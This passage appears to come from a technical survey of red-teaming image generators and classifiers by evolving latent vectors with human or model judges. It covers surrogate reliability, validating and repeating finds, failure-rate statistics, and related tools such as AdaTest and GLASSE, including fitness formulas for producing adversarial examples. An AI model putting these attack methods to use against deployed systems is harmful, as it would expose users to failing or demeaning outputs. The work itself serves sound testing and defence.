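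A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, can replace the person in some or all of the comparisons. Miyazaki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation*, used one to evolve virtual soft robots that moved "adorably", "weirdly" or "solemnly". The model received a row of four snapshots for each of two robots and had to describe the shapes and movements, define the target term and then choose a robot. The program repeated every comparison with the rows swapped and accepted the answer only if the model chose the same robot again.

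Nine students then ran the same kind of search, three for each term. Their first generation contained the same pairs that the model had judged, so Miyazaki and colleagues could compare the choices directly:

| Term | Agreement between model and person |
|---|---|
| Adorably | 43.3% |
| Weirdly | 62.2% |
| Solemnly | 55.6% |

Guessing would give 50%. Each figure comes from 90 choices, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so only the result for "weirdly" clearly differs from chance. Nobody measured how often two people would agree with each other, or how often one person would repeat a choice, so the low figures may partly reflect how hard the task is. The model was also small, with 12 billion parameters in a compressed form that runs on a desktop graphics card. A stronger model with a concrete question about fingers may well do better, but a team would need to test that on the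 kind of failure it is looking for.

The final robots were more similar than expected, given how often people and the model disagreed about pairs. Both evolved large spreading movements for "weirdly" and nearly square bodies for "solemnly". So a model can apparently guide a search in roughly the right direction despite many such disagreements. But people preferred dense bodies for "solemnly", while the model often produced hollow ones, and a red-teamer may care about that kind of detail.

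The experiment also shows why replacing the person with a model is tempting. Each student made 600 comparisons, 30 in each of 20 generations, and they tended to become more tired and less focused. A model judge could spare people much of this work and, when the images are disturbing, much of the exposure to them.

### Unfamiliar failures

A surrogate learns from images people have already judged, but a successful search moves away from those images. The surrogate's predictions are therefore least reliable for the new failures a red-teamer most wants to find. The search makes this worse by selecting candidates with high predicted scores, some of which are high only because the surrogate is wrong.

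For example, suppose the real scores of random candidates have a standard deviation of 1, and so do the surrogate's errors. The best of 20 candidates by predicted score has an average predicted score of 2.6, half of which is error, so its real score averages 1.3. The best of 10,000 has a predicted score of 5.4 and a real score of 2.7. The error has doubled, but so has the real score, so the surrogate still helps. If the errors are twice as large because the candidates are unfamiliar, the best of 10,000 has a much higher predicted score, 8.6, but a lower real score, 1.7.

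Something like this happened when Hall and Yaman repeated their experiment with an automatic score in place of the five raters. The score, from a network trained on people's ratings of photographs, rose over the generations and then levelled off, but new viewers preferred the results to random pictures only 49% of the time, and many of the pictures were blurred. This was a hard test because the network was scoring paintings, but a surrogate in red-teaming also has to score images unlike those it was trained on. SAGE's plain gradient search had a similar problem, since people confirmed only a small share of the failures its classifiers reported.

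People can catch this kind of error by looking at the images the surrogate scores highest. The opposite error is harder to notice. A surrogate trained on fused fingers may give a low score to an image of an arm that bends the wrong way, so the person never sees it. Agreement between person and surrogate can then look excellent, because the person judges only images that scored high enough to be shown.

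A model that reports its uncertainty helps somewhat. A Gaussian process can flag a candidate as unlike anything the rater has judged, so the tool can show it to the rater. A support vector machine does not report uncertainty by default, and a vision-language model may give a wrong judgement with high confidence. A model judge may also have been trained on data similar to the target system's, and so miss that system's faults.

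### A schedule for checking the model's judgements

A team can limit these errors by having a person check the model's judgements of some images, including some it rejected, throughout the search. No study has tested such a schedule of checks for red-teaming. The schedule below assumes that a model judges 200 candidates in each of 20 generations.

| Stage | What the person judges | What the team does with the answers |
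|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 100 pairs that include near misses, and 30 of them again later | Uses the model only if it matches the person nearly as often as the person's own answers match |
| Generations 1 to 5 | 10 pairs from each generation and 10 randomly chosen rejected images | Returns to human judging if fewer than 27 of the last 40 pairs match |
| Generations 6 to 20 | The same check every third generation | Goes back to checking every generation if agreement falls or the model changes |
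| Whenever the model reports a failure | The reported image | Saves it or rejects it |

The limit of 27 suits a model that matched the person 80% of the time before the search. If the model is still that good, it will match the person on fewer than 27 of 40 pairs only about 2% of the time. A model that matched less often at the start needs a lower limit. One that matched only 60% of the time is hardly worth using.

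The pairs must come from the current generation. Miyazaki and colleagues measured agreement only in the first generation, and good agreement there wouldn't show that the model can judge later generations. The person should answer before seeing the model's choice, because Kamalian and colleagues' users may have deferred to the answers already on the screen. The model should judge each pair in both orders. If the team retrains the surrogate on the person's answers, the team should set some aside for testing, since answers used for training can't show how well the surrogate predicts new ones.

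When a check fails, the team should go back to the last population that passed and continue from there with human judgements. Keeping the later generations would preserve whatever mistake the search had been exploiting.

On this schedule, a person looks at 260 images before the search and 300 during it, plus the reported failures. That is about a seventh as many as the 4,000 the model judges, but the preparation alone takes up most of a session. The schedule makes sense for a long search, a failure that the team will look for again in the next version of the generator, or material that people should see as little of as possible.

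The schedule is weakest on the rejected images, because the person sees only 100 of nearly 4,000 over the whole search. If none of those 100 shows a failure, the failure rate among the rejected images is probably below 3%, but the search could still have missed more than 100 failures. If the person finds a failure, the team should start a new search from it, because it matters more than another hand the model had already recognised.

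## Checking that a find is a real failure

An image that a rater saves is only an apparent failure until someone checks it. A sensible order is to check whether the input is valid, whether the tester is right about the correct answer, whether the failure repeats, how large a region of the latent space produces it, and how often it would occur in ordinary use. In software testing, the first two checks have sometimes rejected most of the finds. The frequency estimate comes last because it can take more judgements than the search itself.

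### Valid inputs and correct answers

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines an input as valid if a person who knows the domain can confidently give it one of the domain's labels. A picture of a car is not a valid input for an animal classifier, although the classifier will still label it as an animal. An input can be valid without being realistic. A crudely edited picture of a dog may look fake, but people can still see that it is a dog.

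Even when an input is valid, the tester may be wrong about its correct label. Testing tools usually start from an image with a known label, such as a handwritten 5, and alter it until the classifier gives another answer. They keep 5 as the correct label throughout. If the alterations have turned the image into a 6 and the classifier answers "6", the tool counts a correct answer as an error.

When the generator itself is the target, the input is the prompt together with the latent vector. This input is valid if a user could plausibly write the prompt and the vector passes the outlier tests. The tester can still be wrong about what a correct picture looks like, for example by counting the nurse's little finger as missing when it is behind the cup.

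### How many apparent errors survive

Riccio and Tonella compared five automatic tools. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels. Sinvad, by Kang and colleagues, adds a random amount to one number at a time in a latent vector. Feature Perturbations alters the values in a generator's first layers, and DeepJanus represents a digit as curves and moves their control points.

The tools attacked classifiers of handwritten digits, house numbers and everyday photographs. For each of the two digit tasks, every tool produced 100 misclassified images that were supposed to show a 5. For the photographs, four tools each produced 20 images that were supposed to show a pizza. DeepJanus produced none because it had no suitable way to represent photographs.

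Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 crowd workers and had two of them label each image with the digit or object it showed, or mark it as outside the domain. They left out images on which the two workers disagreed. In the table, "label kept" is the percentage of valid images whose content still matched the tool's label.

| Tool | Handwritten digits: valid | Label kept | House numbers: valid | Label kept | Photographs: valid | Label kept |
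|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

Sinvad's images of house numbers looked convincing, but most no longer showed a 5. The two assessors agreed on whether an image was valid for 74 of the 100 images, and they accepted 67 of those as valid. Only about six of the 67 had kept their label, so most of the apparent errors were not errors. A few may have been errors of another kind, for example if an image had become a 1 and the classifier called it a 7.

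Riccio and Tonella suggest that Sinvad did badly because, unlike Feature Perturbations, it doesn't keep the generator's internal values within the range seen in training. But people may also have had trouble reading the small pictures of house numbers, since DLFuzz kept only half of its labels on them despite making only slight changes. The results cover only one starting digit.

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, 2024) ran an evolutionary search in the latent spaces of several generators and had 364 people check the results. Each search kept 25 candidates, bred new ones from the best ten, and stopped at the first misclassification. The table shows some results with the larger of two mutation sizes. For each row, the researchers started with 100 latent vectors but discarded those whose first image the classifier already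 misclassified.

| Task | Generator | Misclassified images | Both assessors said valid | Valid with label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | GAN | 96 | 67 | 42 |
| House numbers | GAN | 83 | 30 | 15 |
| House numbers | Diffusion model | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| Small photographs of animals and vehicles | Diffusion model | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| Pizzas | Diffusion model | 73 | 73 | 63 |

The share of misclassifications that survived both checks ranges from 4% to 86%, so a team has to check its finds instead of assuming that a standard fraction are real. Stopping the search at the first misclassification may lower that share, because the image is then just past the point where the classifier's answer changes, and people may also be unsure which of the two labels is right.

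Automatic validators are a poor substitute for people here. Riccio and Tonella tested two, both based on a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. A bad reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike the training data. The validators agreed with people 78% of the time on average. A validator that approved everything would have scored 88% by the same average, because people had accepted most of the images. Neither validator rejected any of the seven house numbers from Sinvad that people considered invalid. Validators of this kind also don't check whether the label has changed.

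### Why fresh raters should check the finds

A person guiding the search can reject these cases as they arise, for example by not selecting a 5 that has started to look like a 6. The tools in these studies ran without anyone doing this, so a human-guided search should have fewer of its finds thrown out when they are checked.

A rater may not notice that one digit has turned into another, because the change is gradual. Someone who has watched the gap in a 5 close over ten screens may still see a 5 when a newcomer would see a 6. This is an inference, since no published study has tested it with people who evolve images.

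The nearest evidence comes from vision research. Frey and Whitney (2026), in *Slow change blindness from serial dependence*, showed 198 people a cartoon couch that slowly changed colour. Although they were looking straight at it, 78% didn't notice the change. When asked for the couch's current colour, people tended to choose an earlier one. The bias also appeared in a laboratory version in which 12 people did the task many times and knew what to expect. However, the images in an evolutionary search change in visible steps from one screen to the next, which may be easier to notice than the couch's continuous change.

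The bias can also go the other way. Liaci, Fischer and colleagues (2018), in *Positive and negative hysteresis effects*, showed people series of nine pictures in order. People held on to their first interpretation too long when viewing a drawing of cubes that could point in two directions, but switched too early when viewing versions of the Mona Lisa whose mouth gradually changed between happy and sad. A red-teamer might therefore overlook a malformed hand or see one too soon.

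In either case, the remedy is to have people who took no part in the search judge the finds. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), a public red-teaming exercise for text-to-image models, similarly had five trained raters check each submitted example. The organisers already knew the expected answer for 10% of the items, and the raters' average accuracy on those was 92%.

The question raters are asked matters too. In their study of truncation, Merabishvili and colleagues removed all information about how the images were made, but they told the assessors which class each image was supposed to show and asked whether it was a valid example. Riccio and Tonella asked which digit each image showed, which is better because it doesn't suggest an answer. For the nurse and the cup, a team could mix the finds with ordinary images from the same prompt and ask what, if anything, is wrong with each picture. If the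 fresh raters also object to the hands in a tenth of the ordinary images, their agreement about the finds is weaker evidence of a real failure.

A team should report the number of finds before and after this check, as *Adversarial NLI* (2019) and *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021) do. In both, people tried to fool models, the first on whether one text follows from another and the second on questions about pictures. When the failure is a demeaning image rather than a wrong number of fingers, raters can sincerely disagree, so the report should give their votes.

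### Repeating the failure

The simplest test is to generate the image again from the archived vector and settings, preferably on another machine. If the result differs, either the archive is incomplete or the failure depends on tiny rounding differences, which is possible near the sharp borders that Lobashev and colleagues found.

If the sampler adds fresh noise at every step, reproducing one image exactly isn't enough, because users get new noise each time. The team should keep the starting noise, redraw the later noise perhaps 20 times, and report how many images fail.

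If the target is a classifier, the team should save the image as an ordinary file, reload it and classify it again. Generators produce fractional pixel values, which saving rounds off, and an error that disappears after rounding would not occur with ordinary image files. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* reran the model on questions where the human annotators all agreed. The model answered about 0.1% of them correctly, so nearly all of those failures repeated.

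### Measuring the region around a find

To measure the region around a find, the program makes new vectors at increasing distances from it, and raters judge the resulting images. The length-preserving mutation rule from He and colleagues works well for this. Testing 20 images at each of four mutation strengths takes 80 judgements. The estimate at each strength is still rough, because a measured failure rate of 50% among 20 images has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

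The next table compares the expected results for a rare failure and a common one in the simple case from the earlier estimates, where a failure occurs beyond a threshold along one direction. Each find lies 0.25 standard deviations past its threshold.

| Mutation strength b | Angle from the find | Images that fail, if the overall rate is 1 in a million | Images that fail, if the overall rate is 1 in 100 |
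|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 99% | 99% |
| 0.25 | 14° | 64% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 30° | 20% | 42% |
| 0.7 | 44° | 5% | 24% |
| 1 | 90° | 0.0001% | 1% |

Close to the find, the two failures look almost the same, although one is 10,000 times as common as the other. A high share at b = 0.1 shows that the find isn't an isolated point, but it is very little evidence of how often users would land in the region. The larger steps are more informative, but a real region may have a complicated shape, so they aren't a sound basis for calculating the overall rate.

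### How often ordinary use would reach it

A team has to estimate the overall failure rate from images generated from random latent vectors, with the prompt, guidance and truncation that users get. Suppose it judges 300 such images and finds no failures. If the true rate were 1%, the probability of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, if it finds no failures in n images, it can say with the same confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

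This is a weak assurance for a popular product. A rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 10,000 failures in a million images. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, someone would have to judge 30,000 images, which would take about 42 hours at five seconds each. A limit of one in a million would take more than 4,000 hours.

An automatic detector can do most of the checking if the team knows what share of failures it misses. If it catches 80% of them and finds none in 30,000 images, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1.25 in 10,000. The team should measure that 80% on failures it didn't use to build the detector, and even then the figure may be too high for unfamiliar kinds of failure.

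If the sample contains failures, the report should give a range for the failure rate. Three failures in 300 images suggest a rate of 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. The sample should also be new, because images from the first screens of the search may have led the team to choose this failure, and counting them would make it look more common than it is.

All of these figures apply to one prompt. If the model draws hands wrongly in 1% of pictures of nurses with cups, it may do so more or less often for other prompts, so estimating the failure rate for the whole product requires testing prompts in roughly the proportions that users write them.

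A search's success rate can't replace this sample, because a search is designed to find failures. Most of SAGE's searches on Stable Diffusion 2.1 ended in a confirmed failure, although images generated from random vectors rarely lacked the requested object.

Success rates also depend on what the researchers divide by. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepHunter, a tool that alters pixels, found an error for 72% of the small photographs it started from, but only 6% of the images it generated caused an error. In Merabishvili and colleagues' baseline, people accepted 11 of 25 screened digits, but the 11 came from 504 random starting vectors, so only 2.2% of the vectors led to an accepted failure. A success rate can also be meaningless without a validity check. In Mzoughi and colleagues' tests, Sinvad scored 100% on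 photographs by generating invalid images, some of them black.

### Twenty finds may be one failure

Twenty confirmed images of fused fingers may all have the same cause, especially if they descend from the same parent. Counting them as 20 failures favors a search that stays in one region of the latent space. For the same reason, *CAFD* (2026), a paper on testing image classifiers, calls it "highly misleading" to use failure rates to compare methods for choosing test images.

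Aghababaeyan and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, estimated the number of distinct faults by grouping similar errors. They clustered misclassified images using features from an image-recognition network and the images' true and predicted labels. One digit classifier made 1,215 errors on the test images. Those errors and its errors on the training images together formed only 85 groups.

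To check whether the groups meant anything, the researchers took each of the ten largest groups and retrained two classifiers on 85% of its images. On average, the retrained classifiers got 67% and 69% of the group's remaining images right, but only 28% and 30% of those in other groups. The groups therefore seem to reflect different causes, though not perfectly, and their number depends on the clustering program's settings.

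A team with 20 images of hands can sort them by eye, but it should also compare the latent vectors that produced them. Two children mutated from the same long vector at b = 0.5 are about 41 degrees apart, while unrelated vectors are almost exactly 90 degrees apart. The program can therefore flag close relatives even if the archive has lost their parents. For two finds from different lineages, the team can generate images along the arc between them. If every image fails the same way, the finds probably belong to one region. If some images are fine, the finds may belong to separate regions or to one curved region.

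A simple measure of variety is the effective number of kinds,

1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …),

where each p is the share of finds of one kind. If 17 of 20 finds show fused fingers, two show extra fingers and one shows a missing finger, the shares are 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, and the effective number is 1.4. If the finds were spread evenly over the three kinds, it would be 3.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues recommend geometric diversity, which needs no sorting. The program puts each image's features in one row of a matrix V and calculates the determinant of VVᵀ. For two images whose rows have length 1 and are separated by an angle θ, the determinant is sin²θ, so it is 0 for identical images and 1 for images with nothing in common. In their tests, the score rose steadily as they added more classes to a set of 100 images. It correlated modestly with the number of distinct faults, at about 0.25 to 0.39. A single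 duplicate makes the score 0, so the team has to remove duplicates first. The team should also compare only sets of the same size.

### What to report

The examples in the table describe an imaginary search for malformed hands.

| What the report should give | Example |
|---|---|
| Target, version, prompt and all settings | An open-weight image model, "a nurse holding a cup", the default sampler and guidance |
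| Definition of failure and instructions to raters | Fused, missing or extra fingers, with the full wording attached |
| Size of the search | 300 images over 15 screens, one rater, three lineages |
| Finds left after each check | 31 saved, 28 with legitimate vectors, 22 confirmed, 20 repeated |
| How the fresh raters worked | Five raters who hadn't seen the search, finds mixed with 40 ordinary images, all votes attached |
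| Region around each find | For a typical find, 13 of 20 images failed at b = 0.25 and 4 of 20 at b = 0.5 |
| Rate in ordinary use | No failures in 300 new random images, so below about 1% for this prompt |
| Variety | Three kinds, effective number 1.4 |
| Material for repeating the finds | Latent vectors, any added noise, parents and images |

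## Choosing between this method and others

Human-guided latent search is a sensible first choice only when the tester controls the latent vectors and the failures are rare, hard for a program to score and visible in near misses. Otherwise, random sampling, automatic search or prompt writing will usually take less of people's time. This advice rests on calculations and on experiments with related methods, because there doesn't seem to be a controlled trial in which people steered latent vectors towards failures.

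### What a direct trial would compare

A fair trial of the methods would use the same generator, prompt, definition of failure and number of judgements for each, and vary only how the program picks the images. Some people would choose parents for the next generation of images, and others would look at images from random latent vectors. Where an automatic score exists, a program could run a third search using that score. Fresh raters would then check all the reported failures without knowing which method produced them.

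The trial could be small if steering helps a lot. Suppose a failure appears in one in 1,300 random images, so someone who looks at 300 of them has about a 20% chance of seeing it. If steering raised that chance to 60%, a trial with 22 or 23 sessions per method would detect the difference about 80% of the time. If steering raised it only to 30%, the trial would need about 290 sessions per method for the same detection rate.

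### Adjusting goals instead of rating candidates

The closest experiments come from interactive search-based software testing, in which a program evolves inputs for the software under test while a person adjusts what it searches for. *An Initial Industrial Evaluation of Interactive Search-Based Testing for Embedded Software*, by Marculescu, Feldt and colleagues, describes a version for engineers at a company that makes off-highway vehicles and their components. The engineers knew the machines well but did not specialize in software testing.

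They tested a component that smooths out sudden changes in a control signal, which could damage a motor. Each candidate test was a list of 20 numbers. The program ran the test and measured 11 features of the result, such as the highest output and the largest sudden rise. For each feature, the engineer set a slider between 0 and 1. A candidate's fitness was

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₁v₁₁,

where each v is the candidate's score on one feature, rescaled so that all the features have the same range, and each w is the setting of that feature's slider. The program ran 300 search steps, plotted the results on graphs and waited for the engineer to move the sliders or save a test. This is interactive evolution only in Takagi's broad sense, because the program still computes the scores.

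Marculescu and colleagues chose sliders partly because judging complicated candidates one at a time is tiring and hard to do consistently. The engineer set at most 11 sliders per round. In a later version of the tool, each search step tested one candidate. If the earlier version did the same, each round covered 300 candidates, which a rater would need 15 screens of 20 images to see. The engineer could also give the program a direction when none of the current candidates was good, whereas a red-teamer looking at 20 images of faultless hands can't do that by picking parents.

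Four engineers completed a 15-minute trial. Three said they would add some of the tests they found to their regular collection. One engineer found a test with large swings in the input and called it "something a human tester may not think to check for".

A larger experiment compared the method with designing tests by hand. Marculescu, Poulding and colleagues (2015), in *Tester Interactivity makes a Difference in Search-Based Software Testing*, recruited 58 master's students to test a program that sorts points into clusters. Each test consisted of 60 points and the number of clusters to find. Every student did two 45-minute sessions in random order, one using the search tool and one arranging points by hand. They saved any tests they found interesting, 4,154 with the tool and 461 by hand.

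The researchers sorted all of these tests into six groups by how the clustering program behaved. Two groups contained only tests from the tool (about 46% of its tests), and two contained only handmade tests (29% of them). The number of groups was arbitrary, and the experiment measured variety but did not count faults. Still, the results suggest that a team will learn more from two different methods than from using one twice.

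To find out what the students had contributed, Marculescu and colleagues repeated each search with all the sliders fixed at the same setting. The results differed from the students' on most features, and the searches without a person generally came closer to the program's targets, as expected, since a program optimises a goal better when nobody keeps changing it. A person is useful for deciding what to look for. If a red-teamer already knows that and a program can measure it, there is little reason to involve a person in the search.

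On the NASA Task Load Index, students rated the slider tool as more mentally demanding than manual testing after the first session, and as taking more effort after both. Their ratings of frustration and of their own performance didn't differ significantly. None of the students rated candidates one by one, as in the usual form of interactive evolution, so the experiment can't show whether sliders are less tiring than that. Sliders probably reduce the number of judgements, but each one may be harder because the user has to work out how a slider will affect tests that don't exist yet.

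### Failures that the tester doesn't notice

A later study showed that a search can reach a failure without the person realising it. In *Transferring Interactive Search-Based Software Testing to Industry*, Marculescu, Feldt and colleagues (2018) tested a software component that moves a signal gradually from one value to another. They made 15 copies and planted a different fault in each. In the laboratory, the search program produced tests that made every faulty copy behave measurably differently from the original.

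Three engineers then tried the tool at their workplace for one to two hours each. They practised on the correct version and tested five faulty ones, knowing that each contained a fault but not what it was. In all 15 combinations of engineer and fault, the engineer's tests produced a difference on at least one of the measures that the researchers calculated afterwards. There was a difference in the goals shown on screen in only 10.

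The tool displayed 100 tests at a time, with a separate graph for each pair of goals, and the engineers often couldn't tell which tests were unusual or why. The researchers concluded that the display wasn't clear enough for practical use, and the tool had not yet been used in a live project. They also report that users lost interest when a calculation took five to seven minutes. A slow video generator could easily take that long, though Kumada and colleagues' diffusion model would need only about 90 seconds for a screen of 20 images.

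A grid of images avoids some of these problems because the red-teamer sees the hands themselves. Adding sliders could still help. A program might measure how many fingers a detector finds, how much they overlap and how long the thumb is. The red-teamer could then give more weight to overlap, let the program breed several generations and look at the best 20. But the search would not select for an arm that bends the wrong way, because none of the three measures covers it. Marculescu and colleagues had the same difficulty choosing goals for their tool, and recommend checking them with practitioners throughout a project.

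### Building on failures that people mark

Other tools let people mark failures and then propose similar cases. One is AdaVision, the tool from *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* that helped people find almost twice as many errors as a version that didn't build on earlier failures. It works with embeddings, which here are lists of numbers that describe the content of a picture or a phrase:

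1. The user describes a kind of picture, such as "stop sign", and the program retrieves matching pictures from a collection of 5 billion.
2. The target model processes the pictures, and the user marks some of the results as passed, failed or off topic.
3. The program takes up to three marked pictures, preferring failures, and blends their embeddings with random weights. It then uses spherical interpolation to combine this blend with the embedding of the description.
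4. It retrieves the pictures closest to the result. A small classifier trained on the user's marks puts the likely failures first.

Steps 2 and 3 resemble selection and crossover. But the program retrieves existing pictures, so it can't create artifacts by breeding overlong vectors. It also can't find a failure on a picture that isn't in the collection. According to the paper, an image generator could replace the collection, which would bring the method much closer to latent search.

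In the user study, each person had 15 to 20 minutes with each version. Using AdaVision, 12 of the 40 participants found at least two distinct kinds of picture on which the target often failed, compared with one participant using the simpler version. People rated the difficulty of the work at 3.05 out of 5 with AdaVision and 4.10 with the simpler version. The students in Marculescu and colleagues' experiment had found their search tool harder than manual work, so the effect on workload seems to depend on the task people are given. AdaVision users judge whether the model got a picture wrong, and the program also suggests what to try next.

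A separate test helps to show how much of the gain came from building on failures. One of the researchers labelled the first 100 pictures the program retrieved for each of 12 topics, with and without this feedback. The feedback made no difference until the program had a few failures to work from, but after that the program found considerably more failures with it. This is encouraging for human-guided latent search, but someone has to find the first few failures or near misses by other means.

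The paper also compares AdaVision with Domino, a program that groups a classifier's errors and describes each group. The researchers collected new pictures to match the descriptions from both methods. A strong image classifier failed on 28.5% of the pictures for AdaVision's topics and on 7% to 9% of those for Domino's. The researchers left out many of Domino's descriptions because they made no sense, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal". The result doesn't show that people guide a search better than an automatic score would, because Domino only sorts the errors in an existing test set, while AdaVision's users could search 5 billion pictures.

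### The same idea with text

AdaVision took several of its ideas from AdaTest, a tool for testing language software. AdaTest gives a language model about seven existing tests and asks it to write more like them (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022, *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*). The tests closest to failing usually come last, where they have the most influence. The language model writes 25 to 150 new tests. AdaTest runs these on the target and shows the user those with the highest failure scores. Tests the user accepts as valid can serve as examples in the next round.

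One user was looking for negative sentences that a classifier would label as positive. They accepted four proposed sentences, each saying that something wasn't good, and the classifier's probability for "positive" rose from 0 to 0.28, 0.6 and then 0.94. All four are plainly negative, so a person reading them without the scores would have had no reason to think one was closer to being misclassified than another. The program's scores showed the progress, and the user checked that the tests were valid.

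Ribeiro and Lundberg tested AdaTest with two groups. The first was ten people with a background in machine learning, who had eight minutes per task. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, an existing tool in which people write tests from templates. The second was 24 people without technical training, who looked for acceptable political statements that a content filter would flag as toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as when they wrote every statement themselves.

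The people in the second group always wrote their own statements first, so they had more practice by the time they used AdaTest. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could account for a factor of 2.5 at most, which leaves at least a fourfold gain. They attribute most of that gain to the language model's exploration, combined with building on failed tests.

Half of the second group described themselves as progressive and half as conservative, and everyone wrote statements for both sides. Other people then judged whether they might post these statements themselves. They approved statements about twice as often when the writer held the political view that the statement expressed. A team looking for demeaning images has a similar reason to include people from the groups that the images target.

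A later version of the tool, AdaTest++, gives users more help organising their findings and testing their ideas. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), participants used it to examine GPT-3 and a commercial sentiment classifier, and found failures in 26 topics. The evidence that it supports human strengths such as forming hypotheses is qualitative.

These studies are the best evidence that people can speed up a search by marking promising cases. But in AdaVision the person can see the target's answer beside each picture, and in AdaTest the program also calculates how close each test came to failing. Their results therefore apply most directly when the generator supplies inputs for another system, such as a classifier. When the generator is itself the target, the rater has to notice near misses without this help. Red-teamers would need the method most in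 this case, because a person is hardest to replace there, but it is also the case with the least evidence.

### Automatic search of the latent space

If a program can score the failure, it can search the latent space without a person, though the results depend heavily on the score. SAGE does this by following gradients. Evolutionary search doesn't need gradients, so it also works when the tester can see only the target's outputs.

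Clare and Correia (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Examples through Latent Space Exploration of Generative Adversarial Networks*, used an indirect one. Their program, GLASSE, evolves latent vectors for a GAN that draws handwritten digits. A vector's fitness is

1 − |L − 0.5|,

where L is the discriminator's loss, a measure of how wrong the discriminator is about the image. Clare and Correia aimed for 0.5 to get images on the border between real and fake. The classifier that they wanted to fool plays no part in the score and only checks the images that the search produces. On average, 82% of the generated examples succeeded against classifiers from earlier research on such attacks.

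GLASSE ran for 40 generations with 100 vectors each, which took about 12 minutes. In each generation, every number in a mutated vector had a 10% chance of receiving Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3. This raises the variance by an average of 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 per generation. Without selection, the vectors would be √10, or about 3.2, times their normal length after ten generations. An image generated from such a vector would be almost useless as evidence about the generator, but it can still be a fair test of the classifier if people can read the digit.

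Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, based the fitness directly on the classifier's answer. They tried a score that rewards low confidence in every label, and another that rewards both a close race between the top two labels and a low probability for the correct one. If p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities and c is the probability of the intended label, the second score is

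(1 − |p₁ − p₂|) + (1 − c).

The table shows what this formula gives for an image that should show a 3.

| Classifier's answer | Score |
|---|---|
| 99% for 3, 1% for 9 | 0.03 |
| 1% for 3, 99% for 9 | 1.01 |
| 50% for 3, 50% for 9 | 1.50 |
| 50% for 5, 50% for 9 | 2.00 |

The search therefore ranks images that leave the classifier undecided above images that the classifier gets confidently wrong. A red-teamer might well consider confident mistakes more serious, since a system could refer an image to a person when the classifier is undecided. The search still found thousands of confident mistakes, but it might have found more with a score that favored them.

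With this second score, 35% of the generated digits and 75% of the small photographs were misclassified, compared with 24% and 58% with the first. These figures count every image the search produced, including many that are probably closely related, so they are a poor guide to the number of different failures. Nesmachnow and Toutouh write that people could recognise all the images correctly, but they don't report testing this. It needs testing because Riccio and Tonella's assessors found that many digits from Sinvad, a similar tool, no longer showed the intended number.

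Nesmachnow and Toutouh also ran a local search, which alters one candidate at a time and restarts when it gets stuck. With the same number of evaluations, evolution found 28% more misclassified digits and 36% more misclassified photographs. (The paper gives smaller percentages because it divides the difference by evolution's total.) The advantage was larger for some of the rarer failures. Evolution found 108,399 failures to the local search's 88,217 for images of a 3, and 1,698 to 720 for images of a 9, where failures were rarest.

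The digit search produced 1.5 million images for each score. At five seconds an image, a person would need about 2,000 hours to judge them. A program with a reasonable score can therefore make mistakes and take detours that would use up a person's whole session. People still have to choose the score and check what the program finds.

### Searching prompts

If the tester can't set the latent vector, or the model barely responds to it, the prompt is the main thing left to change. Anyone can write prompts and draw on what they know about a culture, a profession or a recent event. But each attempt takes some invention, so people get through far fewer outputs in a session than they would with a grid of images.

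Programs can also search prompts. Bayesian optimisation can predict which untried prompts are likely to cause a failure and test those first, so it needs fewer queries to the target. An evolutionary search keeps the more successful prompts and varies them. Both methods need a way to score the target's output, usually another model, and will exploit that model's mistakes just as a latent search exploits a poor surrogate.

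An evolutionary search can also fill up with versions of its first success. One remedy is speciation, the subject of *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, which generally means sorting candidates into groups of similar ones that compete mainly within their own group. A new kind of failure can then survive even while it is weaker than the familiar kind. Human-guided latent search could do this by reserving ten places on the screen for fused fingers and ten for arms that bend the wrong way. Each group would get fewer children, but the red-teamer wouldn't have to abandon one failure to follow the other.

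In *GPT-Red*, a trained attacker model had a higher success rate than human red-teamers. This is a good reason to consider automated search first for text attacks whose success a program can check, but it is much less informative about images whose harm people have to recognise. Language models have no convenient latent space to search, so the choice for them is between prompts from people, prompts from programs and a mixture of the two, such as AdaTest.

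Testers of image models can also combine the two approaches by trying different prompts until one produces near misses, then keeping that prompt and evolving the latent vectors. If a prompt for a nurse holding a cup produces only perfect hands, a prompt for a violinist or someone tying a shoelace may be a better starting point.

### When random images are enough

Looking at random images is the simplest alternative, and it can work well. Someone who looks at 300 random images, one session's worth, has a 63% chance of finding a failure that appears in one image in 300, and a 95% chance if it appears in one in 100. This works even if they see no near misses, and the sample also gives an estimate of how often users will encounter the failure.

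Reviewing random images is easy to divide among several people. Ten raters can look through 3,000 images in the time one rater needs for 300, which gives them a 95% chance of finding a failure that appears in one image in 1,000. Ten people could also run separate guided searches, but each search would have to reach the failure independently.

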